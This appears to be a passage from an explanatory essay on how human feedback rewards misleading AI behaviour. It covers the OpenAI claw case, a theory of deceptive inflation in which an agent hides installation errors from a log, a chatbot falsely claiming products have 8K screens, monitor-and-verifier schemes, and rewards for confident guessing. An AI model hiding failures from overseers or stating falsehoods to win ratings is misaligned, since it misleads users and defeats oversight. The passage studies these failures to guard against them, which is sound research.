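A second camera would have been another option. Lines of sight to the ball from two different places meet only at the ball, so a small hand that covers it in both views must be there. Robotics researchers often use several views for similar reasons. For a later robot hand, OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes three cameras that help the software "to resolve ambiguities and occlusion". The robot arm in *OHP-RL* (2026), a method for training robots with human guidance, has one camera on its wrist and two more that view the scene from the front and the side. In both projects the images go to the robot's software,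 but a simulator could easily show raters a second view. Even then, raters might not be able to tell whether the hand was gripping the ball or only touching it.

### Was it only a bad display?

A natural objection is that the claw case shows only that the rating screen was badly designed. The raters lacked a piece of information, and the problem went away once the researchers supplied it. On this view, the case is not an argument against human feedback itself.

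The objection is right about where the fault lay. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the reward model and the learning algorithm worked as intended. But to fix the problem, someone had to notice the false grasp and then work out which cue was missing. The training data would not have helped anyone notice it, because the raters' choices could have been consistent, the reward model could have predicted them well, and the policy's score could have kept rising, as in a successful run.

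It was easy to check what the hand was doing. A simulator stores the exact positions of the hand and the ball, and anyone can recognise a failed grasp from the side. Without such a record, or if the checkers share the raters' mistake, the same fault could go unnoticed for much longer. The second step also depends on knowing the particular illusion. White lines correct a mistake about depth, but they would not reveal a grip too weak to lift the ball. The claw is therefore good evidence that people can repair this kind of error after they find it, but weak evidence that they will find it.

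### No evidence of intent

Descriptions of the claw tend to suggest a motive. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick" evaluators, Krakovna and colleagues described a policy that "learned to fool" one, and Dharna and colleagues wrote that a model can "deceptively shape" what a person sees. These words fairly describe the effect on raters, but nothing in the published account shows that the policy intended to mislead anyone or had any representation of the rater.

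The training method doesn't require the policy to know about the camera or the rater. The policy could learn that one region of space gives high scores without any information about why. The people who studied the result traced those scores to the camera and the rater.

OpenAI did not report moving the camera after training, which could have tested whether the policy had learned more than a rewarding position. If it had learned only the position, it would have kept its hand in the old place, where it would no longer have seemed to grasp the ball. A policy that used the camera's location to move its hand into the new line of sight would have learned something about what the viewer could see, though even this would not show that it intended to deceive.

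Ngo and colleagues use the claw to show that human feedback can reward the wrong behaviour even in a simple environment. Separately, they discuss future policies that might use knowledge of how their supervisors will respond to exploit errors only when they are unlikely to be caught, and behave well otherwise. Trial and error was enough to produce the claw's behaviour, because raters approved of a position that was easy to reach, so the claw is not an early case of such a policy.

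## What follows when raters see only part of what happened

The claw's raters judged a grasp from a picture that did not show depth. People who rate language models often have a similarly limited view, because a model may search the web, edit files and run programs before it answers, while the rater sees only the answer or a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes such raters mathematically and works out what RLHF would train a policy to do.

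### A rater who has to guess

Each run of a task passes through a sequence of states, written s. The return G(s) is the sum of the true rewards along the way. The policy sees the states themselves, but the rater sees only observations O(s), such as camera pictures or log entries, and two different runs can produce the same observations. After seeing observations o, the rater forms a belief b(s | o), which gives a probability to each run that might have produced them. The rater then values o at its believed return:

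believed return of o = sum over all runs s of b(s | o) · G(s)

This rater wants exactly what the designers want and is mistaken only about what happened. The rater compares two sets of observations according to the Bradley-Terry model, where each set's score is the return the rater believes it reflects.

Ordinary RLHF makes no allowance for the guesswork and treats a choice between two logs as a choice between two runs. With unlimited labels, the reward model therefore learns the following function, give or take a constant:

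G_obs(s) = believed return of O(s)

Optimisation then looks for the policy with the highest

J_obs = average of G_obs(s) over the policy's runs

The designers wanted the highest J, the average of G(s). J measures true reward and J_obs measures rater reward, which the training reward matches perfectly. Any failure in this setting therefore comes from what the rater can't see, not from a faulty reward model. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, also ends up maximising J_obs.

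### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can value a run too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues measure the two mistakes separately:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Each policy has an average for each kind of error, taken over its runs. The two failures are defined by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

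- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It looks better, and the rater overrates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the reference policy's. The rater underrates it less, but the true result is worse.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because informing the rater is normally good. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to plan. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the adviser learns more about that work, but there is no time left to plan.

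The paper's main theorem assumes that the same states always produce the same observations. Under that assumption, if the policy RLHF selects is best by J_obs but not by J, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

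average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that RLHF selects raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, which means that the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. Either change, together with the changes in J_obs and J, meets one of the definitions.

So the theorem is close to an accounting identity, and it doesn't predict how often RLHF goes wrong or how badly. It does set a minimum for the rater's errors. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as an inequality in which a worse policy can win only if the rater's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true return.

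Neither definition mentions intent. A policy that stumbles on a way to look good counts as deceptive here, as the claw's would.

### A failed installation

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs a graphics card driver and may then try to install a second program that needs it. The rater sees only a log. If the agent tries the second installation normally, the log records whether it succeeded or failed. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that the log shows the attempt only if it succeeds. A failed attempt then leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

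The agent earns 1 point for the driver and 10 for the second program. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt, or 6 if it hid the failure. When only the driver appears in the log, the rater has to estimate the chance that the agent hid a failure. The table gives average returns for two settings that Lang and colleagues tested. In one, the installation works 50% of the time and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the other, the installation works 10% of the time and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

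| Policy | True return, 50% setting | Believed return, 50% setting | True return, 10% setting | Believed return, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the installation works half the time, the agent should attempt it without hiding errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. After a hidden failure, the rater sees a log that could mean a return of 1 or −5, and values it at the average, −2. Hiding errors looks 1 point better on average than showing them, but is half a point worse. It also raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which makes it deceptive inflation.

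When the installation rarely works, the agent should stop after the driver. But a suspicious rater values the short log at −4.4, less than an open failure. RLHF therefore selects the policy of trying the installation openly, which usually fails but in effect proves to the rater that nothing is hidden. This is overjustification, because the true return falls from 1 to −2.5 while the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0.

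A more suspicious rater would have prevented the failure in the 50% setting, because hiding errors no longer gets the best rating once suspicion passes five in six. But if the installation works less than a third of the time, the right choice is to stop, and RLHF produces a wrong policy at every level of suspicion, though the level determines which one. Hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping, because it leaves the same log when the installation fails and a much better one when it succeeds.

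Lang and colleagues checked this by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices. All ten training runs in each setting produced the predicted policy. This confirms the algebra, but it is not evidence about people, because the researchers chose the simulated rater's beliefs.

### When developers know what the rater believes

Part of the problem is that the training software treats the rater's guesses as facts. If the developers knew the belief b exactly, they could look for a return function whose believed returns explain the rater's choices, and train the policy on that function.

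Sometimes several return functions explain the same choices. Adding a change to G makes no difference to the feedback if the rater's beliefs average the change to zero for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, written

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here B is the table of all the rater's beliefs, and ker B contains the changes to the return function that average to zero under every one of those beliefs. Γ adds up the rewards of single states into returns, and im Γ contains every return function it can produce. If zero is the only change in both sets, the feedback determines the true return function up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Otherwise, no number of labels from the same rater can determine it that precisely.

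The driver example is ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Developers can therefore learn from the feedback only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater thinks them equally likely, the true values of 10 points each lead to exactly the same choices as 0 points for a success with errors shown and 20 for one with errors hidden. A policy trained on the 0 and 20 values would hide errors, even though the developers had understood the rater perfectly.

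Another example from the paper, in which an agent installs the programming language Python and may then add a package called NumPy, has no such ambiguity. A failure always appears in the log, but a success appears only if the agent asks for detailed output, which the rater dislikes reading. A silent success therefore looks the same as stopping after Python. But the rewards of single steps add up, so the value of installing Python and stopping can be worked out from other logs that have only one possible meaning. The rater's valuation of the unclear log is a weighted average, with known weights, of that value and the value of a silent success, so subtraction gives the missing value.

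Lang and colleagues corrected for the rater's beliefs in two settings of each example. In the NumPy example, the correction led to the best policy in both settings, where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the driver example, the agent still hid errors in the 50% setting. It correctly stopped after the driver in the 10% setting, but the researchers attributed this to luck because the feedback was ambiguous there too. They also construct a case in which the correction can backfire because some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

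Developers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. A further theorem shows that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The size of that error depends on the beliefs themselves. In the NumPy example, a silent success is worth 5 points more than stopping. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that the unclear log comes from a silent success values it 0.5 points above stopping, and developers recover the 5 points by dividing 0.5 by 0.1. If they wrongly assume 20%, they get 2.5, half the true value. If the rater's real figure is 90% and they assume 80%, they get about 5.6, which is only an eighth too high. Mistakes about events the rater considers unlikely matter most, because the feedback contains little information about them.

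### Which assumptions matter

The theorem compares exactly optimal policies, but its proof works for any two policies where one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other. Even though real training stops early and uses a KL penalty, it still produces at least one of the two failures if it makes a policy look better and perform worse. The KL penalty may keep the damage small.

The assumption that raters never learn matters more. In the model, the rater's belief depends on the log and not on which policy produced it. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the policy and the environment completely and reasons perfectly. In the 50% setting, a rater who knows that the agent always hides errors reads the short log as a certain failure, worth −5. A success is worth 11, so the average is 3, which is the true return. Real raters could move some way towards this if they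 found hidden failures often enough, but someone would have to show them the failures, which don't appear in the log.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between logs by calculating expected returns. They admit that nobody does this but regard the assumption as generous to RLHF, and they support that view with a small example in which RLHF fails to select the best action however raters choose. An agent has three actions, and the results of two of them, one good and one bad, look identical to the rater. The best action usually leads to the good result but occasionally produces the third result, which looks different. If raters prefer the shared appearance, RLHF selects the bad action because it produces that appearance every time. If they prefer the third result, RLHF selects the action that always leads to it.

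The model understates the ways an AI system can mislead a rater. Observations in it depend only on the state of the world, so an agent can't simply tell the rater that all went well. A chatbot's answer is often both the work and the only report on it, which gives a policy more ways to mislead than it has in the installation example.

### Can developers find out what raters believe?

Developers need to know raters' beliefs to correct for them, and behaviour alone may not reveal those beliefs. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, but the user notices only half of the successes. This user will choose in exactly the same pattern as an attentive user whose options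 succeed 30% and 20% of the time, so the observer can't tell the two apart, however many choices it sees.

An observer who can intervene is better able to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence that contradicts one's expectations. The observer makes the user's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test doesn't detect the user who misses half of the successes, because that user sees failures correctly. Biechy and colleagues tested their results on simulated users and a small language model. Their observer also knows less than RLHF developers, who at least know which samples they showed to a rater, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that raters' beliefs can't be inferred.

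It is also unrealistic to assume that a rater has a belief about every state in a run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think in features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true return is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The rater computes the same sum, but uses the strengths they believe are present. If developers know that a rater mistook hovering for grasping, they can attribute the approval to grasping. The approach also covers raters who see everything but lack the knowledge to judge it.

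The raters' feedback determines the true return if the feature strengths they believe in, across all observations, can be combined to give the real strengths in every possible run. This fails if a feature affects the return but no rater considers it. For example, if no rater suspects that the grip is too weak to lift the ball, their choices contain no information about how bad a weak grip is.

According to Lang and Forré, developers can use a larger set of features instead of describing the raters' features exactly, provided the larger set can express whatever the raters' features can and the feedback still determines the return. They suggest taking this set from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal would work only if those representations contain the concepts raters use and someone can work out which of those concepts a rater believes to be present.

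### Beliefs about abilities and about the future

Raters also form beliefs about what an agent can do. Suppose a household robot can carry a glass along a short route past a staircase or a longer route that avoids it. A rater who sees only the beginning of each trip may prefer the short route if the robot seems skilful and the long one if it seems clumsy, even though the rater's goal is the same in both cases.

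*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) adds raters' beliefs about how the agent will act to the usual model of preferences. The theory gives an upper limit on how much worse the trained policy can be, based on how far raters' beliefs are from an ideal set of beliefs. A rater who assumes that the agent will act perfectly from then on would recommend a staircase route to a robot that falls down stairs. In simulated experiments, this assumption often led to worse policies.

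In the work's experiment with human participants, a simple intervention changed what they believed about an agent's abilities, and these beliefs significantly affected which behaviours they preferred. This is evidence that beliefs about ability influence labels, and suggests developers could easily improve labels by telling raters what the agent can do. The experiment doesn't show how much this would improve a deployed system.

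Sometimes the rater lacks information because the outcome hasn't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper. The shopper could not see the products' full details and rated the advice before finding out whether the purchase was suitable. During training, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. This looks like deceptive inflation, although the rater was simulated.

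Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. The chatbot's words could not change how the product performed in the simulation, so false promises no longer raised its ratings, and satisfaction and true benefit rose together. In an online study, chatbots trained this way also gave real people better results and left them more satisfied than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. The method needs a simulation that predicts outcomes roughly correctly, which is easier for a television's resolution than for, say, medical advice.

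Li and colleagues object that methods based on raters' beliefs require someone to write down in advance what a rater might believe, which is impractical for open-ended tasks. They propose showing the evaluator more instead. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the full record of an agent's actions and describes any deception it finds. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The monitor keeps training alongside the agent so that it can adapt to new forms of deception. In tests with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative.

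Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough penalty, deception offers no advantage even if the verifier makes mistakes. But the proof assumes a limit on the verifier's average error in each case, not just across all cases. The guarantee therefore fails if even one kind of deception consistently fools the verifier.

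## How raters' factual mistakes reward false answers

A person who rates a chatbot's answer to a factual question usually sees the whole answer but may not know whether it is true. If a model gives two answers with different dates for when an obscure politician took office, the rater has to pick one, even though nothing in the text shows which is right.

### Where the mistakes come from

A rater who believes the common misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will mark down an answer that denies it, and adding more raters won't help much if most of them believe it too. Other raters don't know whether a claim is true and don't have time to check, because looking up a single claim can take longer than reading the whole answer. They have to judge the answer by how it reads, and a confident, detailed answer seems well informed.

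Instructions can mislead a careful rater too. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. A supporting document correctly states that the book came out in 1949, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949. A rater told to check answers against the document will probably approve, although Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

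Many graders give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that isn't sure loses no points by guessing, even if the grader never mistakes a false answer for a true one.

### An invented example

Suppose raters compare a true answer with a plausible false one. A rater knows the fact, or looks it up, with probability q, and then picks the true answer. Otherwise the rater goes by impression and picks the false answer with probability b. The true answer wins with probability

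q + (1 − q)(1 − b) = 1 − b + qb

The false answer earns more reward when this is below one half, which happens when

q < (b − 0.5) / b

Raters' ignorance alone therefore doesn't reward false answers. If raters who don't know the fact choose at random, b is 0.5 and the threshold is zero, so the true answer wins as long as any rater knows or checks the fact. These random errors only slow training down. The false answer can win when uninformed raters tend to prefer it, because it is more detailed or fits what they already believe. Even if every uninformed rater chooses it, the threshold rises only to one half, so the true answer still wins once more than half of raters know or check the fact.

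With b = 0.7, the threshold is 0.286. The table shows the results for a model that starts out correct 80% of the time, calculated with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

| Share of raters who know or check (q) | How often the true answer wins | Score of true answer minus score of false one | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.1% |
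| 0.1 | 37% | −0.53 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 44% | −0.24 | 26% |
| 0.286 | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 99% |

At q = 0.2, the gap is ln(0.44 / 0.56), or −0.24. Dividing by β gives −2.4, which cuts the odds of a correct answer from 4 to 1 before training to about 0.36 to 1 after it. Training has taught the model to give the answer raters prefer instead of the one it would otherwise have given, and the model need not have forgotten anything in the process.

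The result also changes very quickly around the threshold, because a small β magnifies even a slight majority.

The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model fits the raters' choices on this question perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. The second assumption is the least realistic, because a real reward model rarely sees many labels for the same question and has to generalise from others. It may learn that raters tend to prefer true statements, and so favour the right answer even where raters don't know it. Or it may learn that raters tend to prefer confident answers, and so could reward confident false answers even on questions that raters would have judged correctly.

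### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much wording affects raters' judgements of fact. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and included a baseline with no such instruction. One group of paid raters scored the answers for overall quality, and another group, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

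| Style | Share that raters marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures exclude refusals. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers were the most accurate, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The raters ranked the three styles in the opposite order.

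Even if every error the raters marked was real, they missed at least 43% of the false cautious answers, 79% of the false baseline answers and 91% of the false assertive ones. In terms of the invented example, q was at most about 0.2 for baseline answers and 0.1 for assertive ones.

Pay may explain part of this. Raters earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and the median rater made over £13 an hour, so the typical check took less than three minutes. Scoring a pair for overall quality paid half as much and took half as long. Producing training data is closer to this scoring task, so raters probably catch even fewer errors when they do it.

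Hosking and colleagues based their own percentages on only about 60 answers per style, very roughly a dozen of them false, and they concede that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The differences in true accuracy between the styles could be partly chance. But the gap between the raters' findings and the researchers' is much too large to be explained by chance, at least for baseline and assertive answers.

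Factual errors also had little influence on the quality scores. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may sound more assertive for legitimate reasons.

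Raters also found it hard to judge facts separately from an answer's other qualities. When researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they marked it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor first impression apparently made them suspect errors of every kind.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that this bias changes trained models. Llama 2, the only model in their comparison that they identify as trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than others with the same quality scores, but the models differed in many other ways. Later writers sometimes treat the matter as settled. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, describes reward models as learning raters' preference for confident answers over hedged ones, and presents this as a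 cause of fabrication. The mechanism is plausible, but Hosking and colleagues' single comparison is weak support for it.

### How many labels are wrong

Several groups have looked for errors in HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked a sample of 50 answers that raters had chosen as the better of two, and found that over 40% were factually incorrect. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Raters may also have chosen a false answer over a true one less often than this figure suggests, because some of the rejected answers may have been just as wrong or worse. In those cases the label was correct, even though it rewarded a false answer.

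An audit in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) found a much smaller number. It picked out the 450 most unusual of the 8,552 comparisons in the test portion, and AI arbitrators confirmed 191 of them as label errors, about 2% of the test portion. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the arbitrators did not examine the other 8,102. Three AI models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all comparisons, but many of those disagreements are presumably matters of taste.

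*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with its reward model's predictions, then trained one policy on the altered labels and another on the originals. The policy trained on the altered labels improved more over the starting model. This suggests that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but it doesn't show how many of those mistakes were factual.

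The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. None of them measures how often raters choose a false answer over a true one, which is the number that matters most for the invented example.

Even if we knew how often raters make mistakes, we would not know how much damage the mistakes do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF data after reversing some of the labels at random. In a small reward model, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. In a larger model, it took about 33%. Halving every gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β.

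These mistakes are hard to notice. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices by less than one percentage point. The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A true answer and a false one that read equally well are likely to have a small gap, so factual mistakes may well do disproportionate harm.

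### How firm raters' choices are

Besides being mistaken about the facts, raters may not always have a definite preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF measures genuine preferences at all. They searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When a rater judged how harmful two requests with the same meaning were, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

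Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so such inconsistency doesn't average out as random variation would. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

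Most of this evidence concerns values, where nobody can look up the right answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A factual answer, by contrast, is true or false whatever the rater thinks. But a rater who doesn't know a fact is in much the same position as one who has no opinion. Both have to choose an answer, and small features of the wording may decide which one they pick. Repeating a question would reveal some of this guessing. It wouldn't reveal a misconception, because a person who is sure of something false will give the same wrong label every time.

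Wu tested whether raters would notice if their choice was swapped for the answer they had rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Wu then asked them to explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the screen showed the rejected answer as though they had picked it. Raters did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found similar rates when people chose between photographs of faces.

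In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The screen then showed the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant defended this second answer as "specific and accurate".

This doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after them and ordinary labelling projects don't swap answers. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. The experiment is better evidence about explanations. A developer might ask raters to justify their choices to get them to check the facts, or to find out who did. Wu found that explanations of swapped choices didn't differ in length or timing from explanations of genuine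 ones, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the rater checked anything.

### AI models as raters

An AI rater costs much less than a paid human rater and has learned from far more text than any person has read, so it should recognise many falsehoods that the human would miss. But it still makes mistakes, and two AI raters may make the same ones because they learned from similar text.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, encountered this problem when they built a test of whether reward models can recognise factual errors. Each item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answers were accurate, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The two models disagreed on about 30% of the items, which the researchers discarded. At least one model must have been wrong each time, so their average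 error rate was at least 15%. Any mistakes they shared would make that rate higher, and would remain in the test unless the researchers' spot checks caught them.

The best score on the factuality test was 87.2%, from a judge built on a 72-billion-parameter model, while random guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. These scores date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. But the test is easier than real rating, because it leaves out the items on which the two judges disagreed, which are likely to include the hardest, and because the wrong answers in more than half of the items came from models that were told to insert subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught such errors more easily than the ones language models make naturally.

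Finding the false sentence within a mostly correct answer is harder still. Ma and colleagues collected questions from a commercial search engine and had people label each sentence of the answers, first for whether it matched the supporting documents and then for whether it was true. They trained several reward models on these labels and measured how well each detected false sentences using F1, which reaches 1 only if a model flags every false sentence and no true ones. A conventional reward model that rates whole answers scored 0.26, and their best model, which reasons about the documents before rating each sentence, scored 0.34.

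Wu also tested 15 AI models as raters by telling them that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Most of the models could reread their own explanations. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false reports to accepting 52%. Most of the models also gave up a correctly reported choice when the experimenter disagreed with it, which is a different weakness from not knowing the facts.

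### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Some false answers are rewarded even though no one mistakes them for true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because most tests reward it.

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with a model's initial training on text. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can learn the birthday only from a text that mentions it. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text has no errors and includes examples of people admitting ignorance.

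Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is right with probability p expects p points from a guess and none from abstaining, so it should guess however unsure it is. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A guess is then worth

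p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know".

The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions.

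| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The ranking reverses if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of a point.

Abstaining prevents errors but also loses correct answers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how the answers will be used. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Abstaining at its usual rate had therefore lost about a quarter of the answers it could have got right and prevented about three quarters of its errors.

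Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. They tested this on four leading models with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered all four models' scores, with xAI's Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the same method raised every model's score. Scores also appeared to improve when the questions stated that errors carried no penalty, but there the researchers used a different method that picked the better of two answers, so that result provides little evidence about abstaining.

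The arithmetic correctly shows that the incentive exists, but the experiment used finished models and did not test whether different scoring during development would have produced more honest ones. Its results also suggest that incentives are only part of the cause. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the error-reducing method, so they would have done better by never answering. Tests that reward guessing could have taught them to answer anyway, but their confidence may also just be poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no room for "I would guess".

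*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct support by changing the reward during training. Giving moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Automatic checks, not raters, determined the reward in these experiments.

Kalai and colleagues write mainly about benchmarks, but the problem can be worse with human raters. In the invented example, raters might instead choose between the false answer and "I don't know". If those who can't tell that the answer is false prefer it 90% of the time, because it at least offers something, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. When fewer raters than that recognise the falsehood, the false answer earns more reward than "I don't know", even if the model is certain that the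 answer is wrong. A test that gives no credit for abstaining would give a false answer and "I don't know" the same score.

None of these studies measured the 90%. Refusals greatly lowered quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that raters dislike non-answers. But refusing a reasonable request is not quite the same as admitting that one doesn't know.

### When feedback makes models more truthful

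Feedback training often improves truthfulness, even though raters make factual mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text. When Ma and colleagues trained a policy with their reward model and a second one for usefulness, the share of correct answers rose by up to 30.3%.

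In these cases raters were in a good position to judge. When given a source text, they could check the answer against it. Ma and colleagues encouraged their annotators to search the web and consult reference works, and asked for a short reason for each verdict. Many raters will also recognize famous misconceptions rather than share them, because a misconception becomes famous largely when people correct it in public. A model also has a lot of room to improve on these misconceptions after its initial training, because the training text repeats the uncorrected versions many times.

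Raters are much less likely to catch an error in an obscure date, a technical claim outside their field or a citation that nobody has time to look up. Few raters know the answer, so most can't tell a false claim from a true one when both are stated confidently.

Both effects can occur in the same model. In the invented example, with b = 0.7 and β = 0.1, suppose that half of raters know or check the answer to 90% of the questions, but only a tenth do for the other 10%. The model starts out 80% correct on both kinds of question. After training, it is almost always correct on the first kind and about 2% correct on the second, so its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. The difference between the two kinds would be less sharp in practice, because a real reward model applies what it learns from one kind to the other. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a more truthful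 model. If the developer used similar raters to check the answers, even the drop in accuracy on the second kind could look like an improvement.

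## When raters and users reward agreement

People often reveal what they believe or want to hear when they ask a chatbot a question. They might say they think muscle turns into fat without exercise, or mention that they wrote the poem they want assessed. The model can then earn a better rating by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they already believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

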